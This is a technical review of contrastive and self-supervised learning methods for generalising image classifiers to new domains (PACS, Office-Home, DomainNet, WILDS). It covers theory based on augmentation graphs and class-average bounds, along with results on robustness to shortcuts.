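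A batch of 256 images gives each SimCLR anchor 510 negatives, and getting more requires a larger batch and more memory. MoCo (momentum contrast) avoids this by keeping features from earlier batches in a queue and using them as negatives. The difficulty is that the encoder changes at every step, so features in the queue soon go out of date. MoCo therefore computes them with a second encoder that changes slowly. After each step, the second encoder's weights θ_k move a small part of the way towards the main encoder's weights θ_q:

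θ_k ← mθ_k + (1 − m)θ_q

With m = 0.999, they move a thousandth of the way.

Some related methods use no negatives. BYOL trains one network to predict the output of a slowly changing copy of itself for another view of the same image. DINO similarly trains a student to match a slowly changing teacher, but both output probability distributions instead of plain vectors. Without negatives, a network could satisfy such a loss by giving every image the same output, a failure called collapse. BYOL avoids this by adding a prediction layer to the trained network only and sending no gradient through the copy, and DINO by centring and sharpening the teacher's outputs. SwAV is a clustering method that assigns each view to one of a set of learned prototypes and trains the network to predict the assignment of one view from the other. It avoids collapse by spreading each batch evenly over the prototypes.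 Some papers call SwAV, and even BYOL, contrastive.

### Why the plain loss suits several domains poorly

Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of photographs, paintings and sketches, and the anchor is a photograph of a giraffe. About two-thirds of the negatives are paintings or sketches. The encoder can rule them all out by recognising that the anchor is a photograph, without recognising a giraffe. Both views of the anchor share this cue, since cropping and changing colours don't turn a photograph into a sketch. The encoder still needs content to tell one photograph from another, but the objective doesn't align its features for photographed giraffes with its features for drawn ones. Both views in a positive pair come from the same image, so a photograph never forms a positive pair with a sketch. If a batch contains both a photographed giraffe and a drawn one, the objective treats them as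 negatives.

Lee, Kim and Lee (2024), in *DomCLP*, put part of this argument into symbols. They write a feature vector as z = c + d, where c holds content that all domains share and d holds what is peculiar to the domain. For an anchor i and a negative k that shows the same content in another domain, c_k is close to c_i, so the similarity is about

z_i · z_k ≈ |c_i|² + c_i·d_k + d_i·c_i + d_i·d_k

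The loss pushes this similarity down, which can happen by shrinking c_i or by making d_i and d_k point in opposite directions. These changes weaken the shared content and strengthen the style. However, the algebra covers only the negatives. The positive pair favours keeping c, because both views contain it, so the algebra alone can't determine which features the model ends up with. Lee and colleagues also plotted the features that SimCLR learned on PACS, and these clustered more clearly by domain than by class.

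*Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with two classes and two domains, where the encoder trains on only one domain. The encoder maps the two classes to separate arcs of a circle, which minimises the contrastive loss and separates the classes perfectly. In the other domain, the same encoder puts each class on the wrong arc, so the classifier gets 0% right. With augmentations strong enough to make the two domains overlap, the classifier gets 100% right. The example shows that minimising the loss doesn't guarantee accuracy in a new domain, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would find such a bad encoder.

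The measured results are also poor. Lee and colleagues report an experiment in which a ResNet-18 is pre-trained from scratch on unlabelled images from three PACS domains, then a linear classifier is trained on 1% of the labels and tested on the fourth domain. An improved SimCLR reached 25.9%, an improved MoCo 21.9% and BYOL 13.0%. Random guessing among the seven classes would score about 14%. Some of this failure must come from the small amount of data, since three PACS domains contain at most about 8,300 images.

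Wei and colleagues started from ImageNet weights instead and added a contrastive loss to labelled training, as JiGen does with its puzzle. On Office-Home, SimCLR's loss lowered average accuracy from 70.6% to 68.9%. Accuracy was 69.7% with MoCo's loss, 70.7% with BYOL's and 71.5% with SwAV's. The SimCLR and MoCo losses, which push individual images apart, did worst. This fits the explanation above, but BYOL's score on PACS shows that removing the negatives isn't enough when an encoder is trained from scratch.

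### Repairs that use class labels

If the training images have labels, two images of the same class can form a positive pair, even when they come from different domains. Supervised contrastive learning does this. With P(i) as the set of other views in the batch that show the anchor's class, and a running over every view except the anchor, the loss is

ℓ_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p in P(i)} log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_p)/τ) / Σ_a exp(sim(z_i, z_a)/τ) ]

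A photo and a drawing of a giraffe can now form a positive pair. However, the method needs a class label for each image, so it is no longer self-supervised. The same is true of the three methods below.

**SelfReg**, from Kim, Park and colleagues (2021), in *SelfReg*, is supervised despite its full name, "self-supervised contrastive regularization". It uses same-class positives and no negatives, because negatives can make training unstable unless the batch happens to contain useful ones. For each image i, it picks a random image j of the same class from the batch and adds the loss

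(1/N) Σ ‖z_i − g(z_j)‖²

where g is a small extra network that helps to prevent collapse. A second term replaces g(z_j) with a blend of two such outputs, which can come from different domains. SelfReg applies both terms to the features and to the classifier's raw scores.

On PACS with ResNet-18, average accuracy over 20 runs rose from 81.12% to 83.62%, and the largest gain was again on sketches (73.33% to 77.47%). Pulling together the raw scores alone accounted for 1.5 points. A training schedule over the domains and weight averaging, which averages snapshots of the network's weights taken during training, together added about 0.6 points. Without these two additions, on the DomainBed software, SelfReg scored 85.6% on PACS with ResNet-50, compared with 85.5% for ERM. Averaged over all seven datasets, SelfReg scored 67.3% and ERM 66.6%, which placed SelfReg second among 15 methods.

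*PCL* (Yao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) starts from the finding that supervised contrastive learning does not work well in domain generalisation when applied directly. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the positive pairs, because a photograph and a sketch of a giraffe can be so different that forcing their features together harms the encoder. PCL instead gives each class a proxy, a vector that represents the whole class, and compares images with proxies. The photograph and the sketch both move towards the giraffe proxy without having to match each other directly.

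*Aggregation of Disentanglement* (2023) also warns about pairs that are too difficult, and builds prototypes for domains instead of classes so that the classifier can use information about the domain. *Generalization Beyond Feature Alignment* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) argues that aligning features makes them less diverse, which could leave the classifier with fewer cues in a new domain.

**DCCL**, the method of Wei and colleagues, keeps the cross-domain pairs and adds other links between domains. It has three parts.

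1. The positive for an image is an augmented image of the same class, from any training domain, and the augmentation uses stronger colour changes than usual.
2. Half of the time, the positive is instead the feature vector that a frozen copy of the original pre-trained network gives for the same image. This anchors the new features to the old ones.
3. An extra module learns to reconstruct the frozen network's features from the new ones.

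The anchor is used because ImageNet pre-training already links the domains to some extent. Wei and colleagues measured this by joining any two images of a class whose features lie within some distance of each other, and finding the smallest distance that connects the whole class. On Office-Home, the pre-trained network scored 0.49 (lower is better), and the same network scored 2.85 after ERM training. Labelled training on a few domains seems to break up existing links.

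Wei and colleagues collected these results for ResNet-50, mostly from the original papers. Each figure is the average accuracy (%) over the left-out domains. SWAD averages model weights and uses no contrastive loss. TerraIncognita is DomainBed's set of wildlife photographs.

| Benchmark | ERM | SelfReg | SWAD | PCL | DCCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.2 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 88.7 | 89.1 |
| VLCS | 77.3 | 77.8 | 79.1 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
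| Office-Home | 67.6 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.6 | 73.5 |
| TerraIncognita | 47.8 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| DomainNet | 44.0 | 42.8 | 46.5 | 45.4 | 47.5 |

SelfReg averages 64.2% accuracy over the five benchmarks, the same as ERM. On DomainNet it is 1.2 points below ERM here but was 1.9 points above it in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, because ERM scored 40.9% there and 44.0% here. SWAD, which has no contrastive objective, averages 2.7 points more than ERM. PCL averages only 0.3 points more than SWAD and is less accurate on two benchmarks. DCCL is the most accurate on all five, and averages 1.9 points more than SWAD.

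DCCL seems to help mostly by preserving what the network learned in pre-training, rather than through contrast between domains. Its baseline scored 70.6% on Office-Home, the same as SWAD. Adding only the cross-domain positives and stronger colour changes raised this to 71.8%, while adding only the anchor raised it to 72.3%. The anchor and the reconstruction module together reached 73.1%, and adding the cross-domain positives and stronger colour changes to these brought the score to 73.5%. DCCL's advantage over PCL also grew with better pre-training, from 1.9 points with an ImageNet network to 9.3 points with one pre-trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images (82.5% against 73.2%).

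The cross-domain pairs seem to help a little, despite the objections to aligning distant domains. In a separate test, restricting the positives to the anchor's own domain lowered accuracy from 71.8% to 70.4%. DCCL trains with the labelled loss and a pre-trained network that already links the domains, which may make the distant pairs less harmful.

The largest gain was on the tumour patches from WILDS, where worst-case accuracy rose from 68.3% with ERM to 90.9%. Some of that gain may come from the stronger colour changes alone, because slides from different hospitals differ mainly in staining. On Office-Home, stronger colour changes raised DCCL's accuracy by 0.5 points but lowered ERM's by 0.8.

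These methods can no longer learn from unlabelled images. *Unlocking the Potential of Unlabeled Data in Semi-Supervised Domain Generalization* (2025) restores some of this ability for collections with a few labels. Earlier methods used an unlabelled image only if the model was confident of its class. The new method also uses images whose class the model is unsure of. It treats them as extra negatives in a proxy-based loss and makes positives for them from the classes that the model confuses.

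### Repairs that use only domain labels

Domain labels often need no extra annotation, since a hospital, for example, knows which slides are its own. Several methods use these labels in pre-training and need class labels only to train the final classifier. *Towards Unsupervised Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) posed this problem. Its method, DARLING, weights negatives according to domain, but it barely differs from SimCLR on PACS, scoring 26.2% against 25.9% with 1% of the labels and 39.2% against 40.7% with 5%.

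DomCLP takes all its negatives from the anchor's own domain. If every candidate is a photograph, recognising photographs doesn't help the encoder find the match, so it has to use something else. This also prevents a drawn giraffe from being a negative for a photographed one. A second component trains the network on blends of two images, whose features should match the same blend of the two images' cluster centres.

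With 1% of the labels on PACS, DomCLP reached 62.1%, compared with 55.8% for DN²A, the best earlier method. DN²A uses an image's nearest neighbours in other domains as extra positives, which works only if near neighbours tend to share a class. Most of DomCLP's accuracy came from same-domain negatives. With 5% of the labels and a nearest-neighbour classifier, it reached 60.6% with these negatives alone and 64.0% with its other components added. DomCLP also uses stronger augmentation than SimCLR, so the negatives probably don't explain the whole gap between the two. On DomainNet, DomCLP's lead over DN²A is smaller, at 5 points with 1% of the labels and 0.3 points with 10%.

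Lewis and colleagues take a less drastic approach and keep all the negatives, but give each one its own temperature. A small classifier estimates the probability w that a negative comes from the anchor's domain, and the temperature for that pair is

τ_pair = max(τ_α + τ_β(1/D − w), τ_min)

Here D is the number of training domains, τ_α is the base temperature, τ_β sets the strength of the adjustment and τ_min is a floor. In one version, w uses the anchor's known domain, and in the other, the classifier estimates the domains of both images. Negatives that appear to come from the anchor's domain get a low temperature, so the loss pushes them away harder. The classifier's training loss does not update the encoder. As the features lose information about the domain, w approaches 1/D and the loss becomes ordinary InfoNCE.

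The effect can be large. For example, with two domains and the settings chosen for the more accurate version (τ_α = 0.175 and τ_β = 1), negatives with w of 0.6 and 0.4 have temperatures of 0.075 and 0.275. If both have a similarity of 0.5 to the anchor, the loss pushes the first away more than 450 times as strongly as the second.

So far the evidence comes from a toy problem, telling handwritten 3s from 5s, where guessing would score 50%. The digits were red in one training domain and blue in the other, and the test digits were green. Lewis and colleagues pre-trained without digit labels, then trained a linear classifier on 69 labelled images.

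| Method | Accuracy on green digits (%) | Accuracy on red and blue digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard contrastive learning | 78.4 | 88.0 |
| Same-domain negatives only | 72.8 | 89.6 |
| Adaptive temperature, anchor's domain known | 80.7 | 92.9 |
| Adaptive temperature, both domains estimated | 81.9 | 94.5 |
| Standard, with random colour changes | 97.8 | 97.6 |

Using only same-domain negatives did worse than the standard loss here, although it had worked well for DomCLP. With ten times as many labels, same-domain negatives did better, scoring 85.6% against 77.4% for the standard loss, and the adaptive versions reached about 90%. The adaptive method also needs a low base temperature. At 0.5 or above, nearly every setting scored about 50% on green digits.

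Random colour changes easily beat every other method. Lewis and colleagues treat them as an upper bound because a developer would have to know in advance that the domains differ in colour. It is unclear, for example, which augmentation would imitate the difference between two hospitals. The adaptive temperature also depends on some overlap between the domains. In the main experiment, the shade varied from digit to digit within each domain. When every digit in a domain had exactly the same colour, both versions still recognised red and blue digits about 97% of the time but did no better than guessing on green ones.

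## Why would features learned without labels carry over to a new domain?

The older answer, from research on domain adaptation, is that features carry over when they look the same in every domain. If you can't tell from the features whether an image is a photo or a sketch, a classifier that works on sketches should also work on photos. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) apply this idea by training a second head to classify examples as coming from the labelled source domain or the unlabelled target domain, and training the encoder to make that head fail.

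A known weakness of this approach is that the encoder can hide the domain perfectly and still get every photo wrong. This happens if it gives clock photos the features of butterfly sketches, and butterfly photos the features of clock sketches. The adversarial loss doesn't rule this out, because the photos have no labels.

Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, found that contrastive features can transfer without hiding the domain. They pre-trained SwAV on unlabelled images from both the source and target domains of a reduced DomainNet (40 classes, four domains), then fine-tuned it on labelled source images. A linear classifier misidentified the domain 8% of the time on the contrastive features, compared with 14% on DANN's features. Two domains were about as easy to tell apart in the contrastive features as two classes.

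Accuracy on the target domain was still similar to that of methods designed for adaptation. For each rival method, the table below shows the better of its results with ordinary and strong augmentations. SENTRY is an adaptation method that trains on its own predictions for target images. Living-17 and Entity-30 come from ImageNet, and their domains contain different subtypes of the same class, such as gibbons in one and gorillas in the other.

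| Test | ERM (%) | DANN (%) | SENTRY (%) | Contrastive pre-training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, average of 12 domain pairs | 37.7 | 45.8 | 31.6 | 44.9 |
| Living-17 | 63.3 | 71.3 | 75.5 | 75.1 |
| Entity-30 | 52.7 | 57.5 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 57.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 | 75.4 |

Shen and colleagues gave the competing methods one advantage by choosing those methods' settings according to accuracy on the target test set. But SENTRY also does better if training stops at the point of highest source accuracy, reaching 79.2% on Living-17 and 63.5% on Entity-30, ahead of contrastive pre-training on both. So contrastive pre-training is competitive with these methods, but not clearly better.

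### The augmentation graph

To explain the result, Shen and colleagues use a graph from HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*. Its nodes are all the augmented images that could occur, not just those in a dataset. The weight of the edge between two nodes x and x′ is the probability that augmenting one random original x̄ twice produces this pair:

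w(x, x′) = E[ A(x | x̄) · A(x′ | x̄) ]

Here A(x | x̄) is the probability that augmenting x̄ gives x, so the edge weight is the probability of drawing x and x′ as a positive pair.

Photos of two very different French bulldogs may have no augmented image in common, but a chain of other bulldog photos can connect them, with each neighbouring pair similar enough to share a crop. Almost nothing connects a bulldog photo to a cat photo, so classes form clusters in the graph without any labels.

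A contrastive objective can recover these clusters. The spectral contrastive loss, which HaoChen and colleagues designed to make this provable, is

L(f) = −2 E[ f(x)ᵀf(x⁺) ] + E[ (f(x)ᵀf(x⁻))² ]

where x⁺ is the positive for x and x⁻ is a negative. Unlike InfoNCE, it squares the negative similarities instead of passing them through exponentials and a logarithm. In linear-probe tests, its features matched or beat those of several strong methods, including SimCLR.

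The advantage of the squares is that the loss becomes a matrix approximation. Let w(x) be the total weight of the edges at x, and let Ā be the matrix with entries w(x, x′)/√(w(x)w(x′)). Let F be the matrix whose row for x is √w(x) · f(x). Then expanding ‖Ā − FFᵀ‖² gives, for each pair of nodes,

- a constant that doesn't depend on the encoder,
- −2w(x, x′) f(x)ᵀf(x′), which sums to the positive part of the loss,
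- w(x)w(x′)(f(x)ᵀf(x′))², which sums to the negative part.

Minimising the loss is therefore the same as finding the best approximation to Ā. With k features, this approximation keeps the eigenvectors of Ā with the k largest eigenvalues. The encoder thus learns only the k strongest patterns of connection in the graph, provided that the network is flexible enough to represent them.

HaoChen and colleagues used this to bound the error of a linear probe. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the error is at most e/c², where e is the error of the best possible classifier that sees only an augmented image, and c measures how well connected the graph is. However the graph is divided into k/2 parts, at least one part has a share c or more of its edge weight leading out of it. The guarantee applies only to test images from the same distribution as the training images.

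### Four images

Shen and colleagues extended the analysis to two domains, starting with an example of four images: a clock sketch, a butterfly sketch, a clock photo and a butterfly photo. Only the sketches have labels. Four weights describe the graph (α and β here are unrelated to JiGen's settings):

- ρ connects an image to its own type, such as one clock sketch to another.
- α connects images of the same class in different domains.
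- β connects images of different classes in the same domain.
- γ connects images that differ in both class and domain.

Suppose ρ = 0.5, α = 0.2, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1. An augmentation would produce these weights if it kept an image's type about 68% of the time, changed only its domain 14% of the time, only its class 14% of the time, and both about 5% of the time. For instance, a tight crop might remove the evidence of class, and a colour change might remove the evidence of domain.

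The matrix has four eigenvectors, each a pattern of signs over the four images. The table gives their eigenvalues for these weights and for the case where α and γ are swapped.

| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Eigenvalue | Original weights | α and γ swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | ρ + α + β + γ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | ρ + α − β − γ | 0.4 | 0.2 |
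| Domain | + | + | − | − | ρ + β − α − γ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Interaction | + | − | − | + | ρ + γ − α − β | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With the original weights, an encoder with three features keeps the constant, class and domain patterns, in that order, and drops the interaction. Each feature is the sign in the table times the square root of the eigenvalue. The clock sketch becomes (1, 0.63, 0.63) and the butterfly sketch (1, −0.63, 0.63). The sketches differ only in the class feature, so a classifier trained on them uses only that feature. The class feature has the same values in the photos, which are (1, 0.63, −0.63) for the clock and (1, −0.63, −0.63) for the butterfly, so the classifier gets both right. The domain feature still separates photos from sketches perfectly, but this doesn't affect the classifier.

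With α and γ swapped, the encoder drops the class pattern and keeps the interaction. The two sketches then differ only in the interaction feature, which is positive for the clock sketch and negative for the butterfly sketch. These signs are reversed on photos, so the classifier gets every photo wrong. The same could happen to a tumour classifier trained at one hospital if the staining at a second hospital made healthy tissue there look more like the first hospital's tumours than the second hospital's own tumours do.

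Transfer works here when a photo has stronger links to sketches of its own class than to sketches of the other class. It doesn't depend on the encoder keeping a limited number of features. If the encoder kept all four patterns, the classifier's margin in favour of "clock" on the clock photo would be proportional to α − γ, which is 0.1 with the original weights and −0.1 after the swap. Dropping the weakest pattern doubles the margin to 0.2 or −0.2 but doesn't change its sign.

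### The general condition

For r classes and many images, Shen and colleagues use a stochastic block model, a random graph in which the chance of an edge between two images depends only on whether they share a class and a domain. Their theorem requires that

ρ > max(α, β) and min(α, β) > γ

The theorem assumes that augmentation is more likely to preserve an image's class and domain than to change one of them, and more likely to change one than both. A linear classifier trained on an encoder's r + 1 features then has a target error bounded in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of images per class and domain. The bound is tighter when the probability of changing both is further below the probability of changing either one alone. A second result shows that a linear classifier can also predict the domain from the same features, as in the experiments. The theorem extends to more than two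 domains, as long as all of them are in the pre-training data.

They also give an example of eight images in which contrastive pre-training makes no errors, while ERM and DANN can each misclassify a third of the target images. Augmenting a labelled image cannot produce two of the target images, but other target images connect these two to the source. The contrastive loss uses these connections, whereas ERM and DANN can label the two images arbitrarily without raising their training loss. The example shows only that ERM and DANN can fail here, not that they always would.

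Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the block model is much tidier than real images. In *Beyond Separability*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022) proved a similar result for much more general graphs, under a weaker condition that doesn't depend on how α compares with β. Each target class must have clearly stronger links to the same class in the source than to any other source class, and these links must not be too weak compared with the links between clusters in general.

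The weaker condition explains a case that a stricter condition from earlier work could not. Given photos and sketches of dogs and cats, a classifier that learns dog versus cat on photos transfers to sketches, and one that learns photo versus sketch on dogs transfers to cats. A theory that requires links across domains to be stronger than links across classes can explain only one of these results, because class and domain swap roles in the other.

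The proof also led to a better classifier for frozen features. It averages the source features of each class, multiplies these averages by a power of the features' covariance matrix, and picks the class whose result best matches a new image. This roughly estimates which source class a random walk from the new image would end in. On Living-17, with the same pre-trained encoder, accuracy on the target domain was 54.7% for an ordinary linear probe, 67.4% for plain class averages and 72.0% for averages multiplied once by the covariance matrix. On Entity-30, the figures were 46.4%, 62.3% and 65.1%. The plain averages were less accurate than the probe on the source domain, so source accuracy would have been a poor guide to choosing between them.

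### Tests of the condition

Nobody can measure the edges of the full graph directly, so Shen and colleagues estimated how strongly two types of image, such as clock photos and clock sketches, are connected. They trained a classifier to tell augmented images of the two types apart and used its error as the estimate. A higher error indicates a stronger connection.

| Dataset and classifier | Same class, other domain (α) | Same domain, other class (β) | Both differ (γ) |
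|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17, trained from scratch | 36.6 | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| DomainNet, trained from scratch | 27.4 | 32.9 | 25.1 |
| DomainNet, fine-tuned CLIP | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The errors (in percent) satisfy the condition in every row, but the estimates are rough. On DomainNet, α is only 1.1 times γ with one classifier but more than eight times γ with the other, and the order of α and β differs between the two classifiers.

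The next test was whether stronger connections go with higher accuracy. Shen and colleagues fitted the formula

target accuracy ≈ (α/γ)^w₁ · (β/γ)^w₂

to the 12 pairs of DomainNet domains, measuring accuracy as the gain over the worst source for the same target. The fit had an R² of 0.78, meaning that it explained 78% of the variation in SwAV's results. For two versions of MoCo, R² was 0.79 and 0.60, while for DANN and SENTRY it averaged only 0.21. The connections therefore seem to matter specifically for contrastive learning. The evidence is thin, though, because the formula has two free weights and Shen and colleagues judged it on the same 12 pairs they fitted it to. The fitted w₁ was 14.9, so a ratio α/γ that is 10% higher multiplies the predicted gain by about four. Small errors in the estimates could therefore change the predictions a lot.

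Shen and colleagues ran a more direct test by weakening the connections between domains. They trained a classifier to tell the two domains of Living-17 apart, then pre-trained only on the images it classified most confidently, which do the least to connect the domains. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than after pre-training on random subsets of the same size, at all five sizes they tried. This is the best evidence that the connections themselves matter, although the experiment used only the four of the 17 classes whose domains the classifier could distinguish with more than 70% accuracy.

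The last test was whether real features have separate class and domain directions. Shen and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict class on each domain, and another to predict domain, then compared their weights. The class and domain weights were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.02. That is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a standard ResNet-50's 2,048-dimensional feature space would have about the same similarity. The similarity between the class weights from the two domains is more informative. It was 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet, far above chance but also far from the perfect agreement in the four-image example.

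### Domains missing from pre-training

All of these results assume that pre-training includes unlabelled images from the target domain, so they apply to domain adaptation and give no guarantee for domain generalisation. Shen and colleagues' appendix shows how much this matters. The table gives SwAV's target accuracy after pre-training on different unlabelled images and then training on the same labelled source images.

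| Pre-training images | Living-17 (%) | Entity-30 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (best ERM result) | 63.3 | 52.7 |
| Source only | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| Target only | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| Source and target | 75.1 | 62.0 |

Contrastive pre-training without target images was no better than ERM. These tests had a single source domain, so they don't show what happens when pre-training covers several domains and the target resembles some of them. DCCL, for example, adds links between the training domains, and these links are intended to help in a new domain too.

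If pre-training includes no images from the target domain, the loss doesn't constrain their features. Those features depend on how the network extrapolates, and so on the inductive biases of its architecture and training procedure. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) argues that theory can't explain contrastive learning without accounting for these biases, even on familiar data. In *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, HaoChen and Ma (2022) accounted for them in networks of limited capacity and showed that such networks recover the clusters that suit their architecture and ignore many others.

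*The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly finds that when the training pairs aren't diverse enough, many encoders satisfy the contrastive loss equally well, but only some learn features whose geometry preserves the structure of the underlying data. In its experiments, more data didn't solve the problem unless the network also had suitable structural constraints. None of these papers provides a guarantee for an unseen domain, but they suggest that two networks with equally low contrastive loss could behave quite differently there.

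### Bounds based on class averages

Another family of theories starts from hidden classes instead of a graph. In the model of Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, the world contains a set of latent classes that nobody has labelled, and a positive pair consists of two inputs from the same latent class. In the notation of *About contrastive unsupervised representation learning for classification and its convergence* (2020), with π(c) as the probability of class c and D_c as its distribution, the chance of drawing the pair is

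D_sim(x, x⁺) = Σ_c π(c) D_c(x) D_c(x⁺)

The product means that the two inputs are independent once the class is known, as if they were photos of two different giraffes. In practice they are usually two crops of one photo, which share much more than their class. HaoChen and colleagues introduced the augmentation graph partly to avoid the independence assumption.

In return, the model gives a simple bound. Consider a classifier that compares an input's features with the average features μ_c of each class. With one negative per anchor, p as the probability that the negative happens to share the anchor's class, and a loss ℓ scaled so that ℓ(0) = 1, the bound is

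L_sup ≤ (L_con − p)/(1 − p) + estimation error

where L_con is the contrastive loss and L_sup the loss of the classifier, averaged over pairs of classes. The proof has three steps:

1. Replace the features of the positive and the negative with the averages of their classes. Because ℓ is convex, this can't increase the expected loss.
2. Separate out the cases where both come from the same class. There the two averages cancel and the loss is 1, which contributes p in total.
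3. What remains is the classifier's loss, weighted by 1 − p, so rearrange.

If the seven classes in PACS were equally common, p would be 1/7. A contrastive loss of 0.3 would guarantee a classification loss of at most (0.3 − 0.143)/0.857, or about 0.18, before estimation error.

The bound applies when the later task uses the same classes with the same distributions. Alvandi and Rezaei extended it in December 2025 to classes whose distributions have shifted. They write μ′_c for the average features of class c in the new domain and δ_c = μ_c − μ′_c for the shift, and assume that no shift is longer than ε. Then they approximate the loss to first order:

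ℓ(m + Δ) ≈ ℓ(m) + ℓ′(m)Δ, with Δ = f(x)ᵀ(δ_c⁺ − δ_c⁻)

m is the margin of the right class c⁺ over the wrong class c⁻ with the new averages, and Δ is how much larger that margin would be with the old averages. For a general loss, this approximation is reliable only for small shifts. Hinge and logistic loss are convex, so for them the right-hand side is a lower bound on the left for shifts of any size.

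The shift term in the bound is the average of −ℓ′(m)Δ. The loss ℓ falls as the margin grows, so ℓ′ is negative and the term raises the bound if the shift has moved the classes closer together. If features are no longer than R and the slope of the loss is at most L, the term is at most 2LRε. The paper's formulas subtract the largest possible value of their shift term, which would make the guarantee stronger as the shift grew and contradicts the paper's description of the term as a penalty. The sensible reading is that a shift can add up to 2LRε to the loss.

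Even with this correction, the bound has little to offer a developer facing a new domain:

- Calculating the shift requires the class averages in the new domain, and so labelled images from it. Alvandi and Rezaei suggest estimating the pre-training averages by clustering, but that doesn't provide the new ones.
- The classifier in the bound uses the new averages, but the inputs it classifies come from the pre-training distribution. The bound therefore doesn't directly cover a classifier built on old images and used on new ones.
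- The simplified form 2LRε depends only on the length of the shifts, although their direction can matter more.

The four-image example shows why direction matters. Suppose the sketches are the old domain and the photos are the new one. With the original weights, both classes shift by about 1.26 in the domain feature and not at all in the class feature. The two shifts cancel, so Δ is zero, and the classifier is perfect. But with R ≈ 1.34 and L = 1, the simplified penalty is about 3.4, more than three times the loss of a classifier that can't tell the classes apart.

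Using a ResNet-34 trained contrastively on CIFAR-10, Alvandi and Rezaei found that accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell roughly in a straight line as corruptions moved the class averages further. A SimCLR encoder with averages from clustering showed the same pattern. This is only mild support for the theory, because heavier damage to an image both moves its features and makes it harder to recognise, so many other measures of shift would probably show a similar trend.

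Results on PACS are mixed. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 encoder trained without labels, combined with class averages from five labelled samples.

| Domain | Size of shift | Accuracy, two classes (%) | Accuracy, all seven classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 3.43 | 77.2 | 30.8 |
| Art painting | 4.65 | 74.9 | 23.6 |
| Cartoon | 5.50 | 71.7 | 36.7 |
| Sketch | 7.72 | 65.4 | 26.1 |

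With two classes, accuracy falls steadily as the shift grows, as Alvandi and Rezaei expected. With all seven classes, the usual setup for PACS, the pattern disappears. Cartoons have the second-largest shift and the highest accuracy, and art paintings score below sketches despite a much smaller shift.

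## Do self-supervised features rely less on misleading cues than supervised ones?

A supervised network only has to predict the label, so it can use any cue that works. In the tumour data, if the shade of the stain predicts the diagnosis perfectly, the network gains nothing by also learning what a tumour looks like. Researchers call such easy but unreliable cues shortcuts. A self-supervised network is trained without the diagnosis. To reconstruct a slide, or to pick it out from hundreds of others, it needs more than the shade, so its features may still describe the cells when the stain no longer predicts the diagnosis.

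The argument that self-supervised features rely less on misleading cues is strongest for reconstruction. Reconstruction has to account for the whole image, while a contrastive encoder needs only enough information to match two views.

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* by comparing eight training methods on six datasets. Three methods are self-supervised: SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam, a simpler relative of BYOL. Four are auto-encoders, which compress an image into a short vector and then reconstruct the image from it, and one is ordinary supervised training. All eight used the same augmentations, which removes one common source of unfairness.

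### Separating the features from the classifier

A classifier built on a frozen encoder can fail after a shift for two reasons. The features may lack the information it needs, or they may contain it while the linear head (the final classifying layer) relies on a shortcut instead. Shi and colleagues therefore trained two heads on each encoder, one on the original training data and one on a small labelled sample of the shifted data. They then calculated

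linear-head bias: b = acc_OOD(new head) − acc_OOD(original head)

shift sensitivity: s = acc_ID(original head) − acc_OOD(new head)

The bias is the accuracy that the original head did not extract from the features, and the sensitivity is the loss that remains after retraining the head.

The sum b + s is the full drop in accuracy with the original head. Shi and colleagues call this sum "effective robustness" and credit Taori and colleagues, but it leaves out Taori and colleagues' comparison to ordinary models. A raw drop favours weak models, which have less accuracy to lose.

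### The six tests

Two datasets are synthetic. In MNIST-CIFAR, each training image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph, and a 0 always comes with a car and a 1 with an aeroplane. In the shifted data, the pairing is random. In CdSprites, during training, colour identifies which of three simple shapes an image shows, but it doesn't afterwards.

Two more come from WILDS. They are the tumour patches (Camelyon17) and FMoW, in which a model names the type of building or land use in satellite images. The FMoW score is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Shi and colleagues also made versions of both datasets with a planted correlation between domain and label. In the strongest version of the tumour data, two hospitals supply only benign patches and a third only malignant ones.

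The table shows accuracy (%) on the shifted data, averaged over the methods of each type. The first figure in each cell is the original head's accuracy, calculated by subtracting b from the published accuracy, and the second is the retrained head's.

| Test | Supervised | Self-supervised | Auto-encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR, photograph | 50.7 → 51.5 | 51.3 → 86.1 | 50.6 → 79.9 |
| CdSprites, shape | 33.3 → 44.0 | 33.4 → 82.7 | 33.4 → 52.5 |
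| Tumour patches | 79.4 → 86.8 | 81.0 → 89.8 | 55.2 → 86.9 |
| Tumour patches, planted correlation | 67.5 → 73.4 | 76.8 → 80.9 | 65.1 → 83.1 |
| FMoW | 28.7 → 35.6 | 22.3 → 29.6 | 15.5 → 22.8 |
| FMoW, planted correlation | 20.4 → 25.7 | 19.7 → 26.9 | 14.9 → 18.3 |

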